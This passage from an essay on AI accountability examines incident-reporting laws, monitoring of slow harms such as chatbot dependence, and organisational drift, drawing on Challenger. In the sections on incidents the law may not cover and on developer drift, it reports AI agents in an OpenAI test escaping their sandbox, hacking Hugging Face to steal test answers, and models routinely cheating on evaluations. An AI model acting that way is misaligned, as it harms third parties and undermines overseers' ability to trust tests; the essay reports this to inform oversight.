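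For the benefits decision, the head of the agency should be responsible, having chosen to use the model and being able to withdraw it. Courts and equality regulators can also act, but usually after people have lost money. In practice, the blame may fall on a caseworker. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations put a person "in the loop" and then hold that person responsible for errors they had little chance of catching. They cite a 2018 case in which an Uber test car killed a cyclist. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist. A caseworker with two minutes for each file and no explanation of the model's choice also has little chance of catching its errors.

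York's division could work in the agency if the ethics team had the same power to delay a release as the safety team. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go further and have AI companies merge the two teams. Either arrangement would be better than an ethics team that can only write a report.

Research already follows a division like York's. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), ethics researchers study risks such as biased automated decisions, while safety researchers study risks such as those from systems for driving or nuclear power. *Whose Safety?* reports that none of the 2,182 safety papers it examined names Black communities, and that researchers mostly publish documented harms to these communities, for example in health and hiring, as ethics. It concludes that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the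 harm is. The count alone doesn't prove this, because 37% of the papers describe no harm to anybody. Still, an agency that consulted only safety research about its model would find very little about the people it was failing.

Safety engineers would be responsible for analysing the companion chatbot under York's proposal, and under every other position here except those that cover only physical harm or catastrophe. If they don't do it, the job falls to the company's product designers, who can change the chatbot but may earn bonuses based on the hours people spend with it. A doctor or a sister might notice that the man has changed, but neither can change the product. Regulators can, but they have less basis for acting than they do with the benefits agency. European law bans some kinds of manipulative AI, but a person can become dependent on a chatbot that nobody designed to manipulate them.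 The man may also see no reason to complain, while a claimant whose payments stop probably will.

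## Detecting harm after release

The man who spends his evenings with a companion chatbot is unlikely to report a problem, so anyone who wants to know whether it harms him has to investigate. A hazard analysis can't establish this in advance, because it relies on assumptions about how people will behave. The hospital's fault tree depended on radiologists reading every scan carefully, and the chat assistant's developer assumed users would still talk to their friends. Some assumptions are wrong from the start, and others become wrong when staff, models or institutions change.

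After release, incident reports can reveal acute harm, but to find chronic harm, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly and compare them with others.

### What counts as an incident

Reporting duties for general-purpose AI are new. In July 2025 only China and the European Union had them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's governor signed a frontier AI law, SB 53, that September. The main definitions are:

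| | What counts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, which the developer must track and report | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
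| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | 1 January 2026 |
| OECD | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm | Not a law |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* confirms that the reporting duty started in August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law had postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so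 it is unclear which systems the reporting duty covers in the meantime.

The EU's definition may cover some slow harms. The word "indirectly" allows for several steps between the system and the harm, and a breach of rights can continue for years. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 also lists significant drops in accuracy among its examples of an incident or malfunction. If the benefits agency's model wrongly stopped foreign-born claimants' payments month after month, its developer might have to report it even though no single day's errors stood out.

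Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, a developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The report is due within 15 days of the developer becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and disrupted critical infrastructure. These deadlines are hard to apply to chronic harms. If a man who uses a companion chatbot gradually drifts away from his choir, there is no particular day on which the developer becomes aware of it, so it is hard to say when the 15 days would start. Article 73 may not apply to the chatbot anyway, because it covers high-risk systems and a companion chatbot may not count as one.

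California's law depends even more on events. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the harm required for mandatory reporting ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A report must include little more than the date and a brief summary, but a harm that built up over two years has no single date.

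The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident relies least on an event that can be dated, because it includes circumstances and series of events. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as something that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is closer to a near miss than to what safety engineers call a hazard.

### An incident that the law may not cover

Even an event with a clear date can fall outside a reporting law. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

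Arnold and Llerena doubt that SB 53 required a report. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could apply. This kind requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents may simply have used every means available to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena object that regulators would need a report to find out whether these conditions were met. They propose a low threshold for short reports and a higher one for detailed reports, which seems sensible because a short report takes a developer little effort.

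OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly and to the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that EU law covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

### What incident records show and miss

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from voluntary collections. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which AI causes harm. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and the integration harms described earlier. Hoffmann then tested the categories on the random sample of 200 incidents and found that most of the incidents were unintentional.

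The records are most useful for showing how a harm went unnoticed. In Arkansas, an algorithm set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Many people's hours fell sharply although their health had not changed. They complained to the state agency, but neither it nor the supplier found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The software had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the care of more than 19% of the people in the programme.

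Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, because many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. The records do show that simple systems can do serious harm. But they don't include how many people used each system or for how long, so we can't tell from them whether simple systems are more or less dangerous per hour of use than advanced ones.

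Outsiders often can't identify the system involved. For 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. Hoffmann recommends mandatory reporting, which would provide such details.

Even a database of every AI incident in the world would miss harms that never take the form of incidents, and it could have no entry for the man with the chatbot. Hoffmann's method requires a direct link between what the AI did and the harm, and the study excludes AI's energy use, students' over-reliance on AI and the effects of AI companions on relationships.

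### What drug safety monitoring adds

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. These reports work well for detecting rare and distinctive reactions. If a healthy young patient develops liver failure a week after starting a new pill, the doctor will suspect the pill. Reports work badly when a drug makes a common illness more common, because each case has an ordinary explanation.

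The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows the difference. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because of a trial testing whether it prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier and colleagues, 2005) reports that, among 2,586 people, 46 of those taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 person-years. The drug group therefore had about 22 more events than the placebo rate would predict, but no doctor could have identified which events were the additional ones.

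Loneliness, like heart disease, is common and has many causes. A regulator who received 10,000 reports of lonely chatbot users would not know whether that was more than expected. To find out, researchers need to know how much each person used the chatbot, how each person's loneliness changed, and how loneliness changed in similar people who did not use it.

**Exposure.** An AI developer can measure exposure more directly than a drug company, which knows what doctors prescribed but not what patients took. The developer's servers can record how often and for how long each person uses the system. The record should also include the model version and whether the model remembers earlier conversations. The version matters because someone who used one chatbot throughout 2026 may have talked to several different models under the same name.

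Researchers need to follow the same people over time, because a series of snapshots can't show whether the same people are affected each time. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment. Over a year, that would mean 0.15% of regular users if they are the same people every week, but the figure could approach 8% if they are different people every week. The first result would suggest a lasting problem for a few people and the second a passing problem for many, and these call for different remedies. Researchers also have to keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot, because if those it upsets leave, the remaining users will seem to be doing better every year.

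**Comparison.** Developers often release a new feature to some users before others. If they choose the order at random, the delay gives them a comparison group. Suppose a developer adds memory to its chatbot in three stages:

| | January–April | May–August | September–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Memory | Memory | Memory |
| Group B | No memory | Memory | Memory |
| Group C | No memory | No memory | Memory |

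At the end of August, group A has had the memory feature for eight months, group B for four and group C not at all. All three groups have lived through the same summer and the same news, so the season and the news can't explain a difference in loneliness between them. By December everyone has the feature, so there is no group without it left for comparison. To measure the effect after two years, a developer has to keep one group without the feature for that long, which may be hard to justify if the feature is popular.

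### What developers publish

Technology companies already run randomised comparisons to learn which version of a product people use more. The law doesn't require them to publish how the product affects those people over a year. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could meet these requirements without tracking how its users fare over time.

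The EU's rules on monitoring are a better basis for studying slow harm than its rules on incidents. The AI Act's preamble (European Union, 2024) calls on developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, which should include, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Monitoring can pick up a trend before anyone has an incident to report, but the duty doesn't specify which outcomes to follow or for how long.

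What developers have chosen to publish about emotional effects includes OpenAI's attachment estimate and its four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab.

Li and colleagues, who described trajectory neglect, want developers to state which outputs and patterns of use they tested, on whom, with what settings and for how long. The settings matter because memory or a hidden instruction can change how the same model behaves over many sessions. Li and colleagues would test a chatbot with repeated requests, disagreement, changes of topic and pauses between sessions to find out whether it corrects a bad pattern or continues it.

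Li and colleagues also suggest warning signs in real use, such as recommendations that become steadily narrower, or personal details that reappear in an unrelated conversation. Each sign would need its own remedy. If the chatbot keeps relying on a mistaken belief about a user, it should ask the user to confirm or correct it. If it keeps endorsing one side of a quarrel, it could raise other explanations. They present the signs as candidates that still need testing, because a detector will miss some cases and interrupt some people who are fine.

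One of their proposals is to let users report a sequence of conversations without picking out one offending sentence, which would help with the missing date on incident forms.

### Privacy

Following users for years means keeping sensitive records about them, and a developer could use "safety monitoring" as an excuse to keep everything. Li and colleagues accept this objection and would design any study to require consent, collect as little data as possible, limit how long the data is kept and secure access to it.

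Researchers need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect on loneliness in the trial in which people gave up AI. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit 3,200 volunteers without involving its other users. For many questions, it would need only the volunteers' hours of use and their answers to a survey every few months, not their conversations.

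Volunteers may differ from other users, and the people at greatest risk may be the least willing to take part. A group of 3,200 is also too small to detect rare harms such as suicide. To study those, outside researchers could run an agreed analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals. This would still use the records of people who never volunteered, so whether it is justified should depend on how serious the suspected harm is.

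### Warning signs tied to assumptions

A study can take years to produce a result, but a hospital needs to know sooner if its safeguards are weakening. Companies often track general signs of trouble, such as overdue maintenance. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Indicators*, proposes deriving the signs instead from the assumptions in the hazard analysis. A *leading indicator* in this sense is a warning that an assumption is failing, ideally before anyone is hurt.

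The hospital could check one assumption in its fault tree as follows:

- **Assumption:** Radiologists miss no more than 10% of the bleeds that the model misses.
- **Measurement:** Each year the hospital mixes 100 old scans into their normal work. Each contains a bleed that the model has marked as clear.
- **Threshold:** Radiologists miss 17 or more of the 100.
- **Action:** The head of radiology hides the model's verdict until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, and the analyst recalculates the fault tree.

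The threshold is higher than 10 to allow for chance. If the true rate is still 10%, radiologists will miss 17 or more in only about one year in 50. If it has doubled to 20%, the test will detect the change about four times in five. The test takes radiologists some time, and staff have to keep the old scans out of current patients' records. But the alternative is to wait about 20 years for the model to miss 100 new bleeds, and some of those patients would go home untreated.

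The hospital should choose the action before it sees the result. Kroll and colleagues write that what matters is whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, or argues about it again each time. They give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. Nobody had tied that result to an action, and the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

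### The Challenger accident

An organisation can also get used to a warning. In the space shuttle's two booster rockets, rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. Each joint had a second ring in case the first failed. In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the shuttle had come back safely. Over the next few years they found more damage, analysed it, and concluded each time that the safety margin was sufficient and the second ring would hold.

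In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at about 12°C, and gas got past the first ring in two of them. A year later, the forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 12°C. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

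The evidence looked weak partly because the discussion focused on the flights with damage, which took place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. Rings had suffered heat damage on only three of 20 flights at about 19°C or above, but on all four flights at 17°C or below. Anyone who relies on a database of AI incidents risks the same mistake, because the database leaves out the times when nothing went wrong.

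The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and described a process she called the *normalisation of deviance* (*The Challenger Launch Decision*, 1996). People accept a departure from what they expected, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard against which they judge the next one. Vaughan found that NASA's staff had largely followed their own rules, so a check for broken rules would not have revealed the problem. Kroll and colleagues put more emphasis on the pressures at NASA and Thiokol, which kept a few engineers' repeated warnings about the cold from stopping the launch.

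Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the wider pattern in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation works within three limits: it goes out of business if it spends too much, its staff can't cope if it demands too much work, and it has an accident if it takes too many risks. Managers push away from the first limit by cutting costs, and staff push away from the second by finding easier ways to work. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the third limit, and nobody notices it getting closer. Backup safeguards make this worse, because one can fail without any visible effect. The second O-ring, for example, helped make damage to the first seem acceptable.

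Rasmussen proposed making the safety limit visible and teaching people to recognise when they are near it, rather than only telling them to be more careful. The hospital's 100 test scans would do this for radiologists who have slowly come to trust the model.

### Drift among AI developers

There is some evidence that AI companies work under the conditions that lead to drift, but little that drift has happened. Kroll and colleagues list symptoms they see in the industry, including companies that reward releases and growth, safety reviewers who can't veto a launch, and teams that treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety. This is informed judgement, and they did not measure how common these symptoms are. They also cite Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, who testified that the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Her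 testimony is direct, but it concerns one company and a social media product. The FRAM analysis described earlier showed how safeguards at an AI developer could erode, but included no data on whether they were eroding.

A few months before the Hugging Face attack, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". The attack raises the question of whether developers had come to see such cheating as a normal nuisance of testing, much as NASA came to accept eroded O-rings, or had treated each case as a warning and tightened their test environments. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena wrote that outsiders needed to know, among other things, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents beforehand.

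An auditor with access to a company's records could look for drift directly by checking, each time a model exceeded a written safety limit, whether the company changed the model or the limit, and what new evidence it had for the change. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to make somebody responsible for *risk assurance* (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). That person could start by listing these cases.
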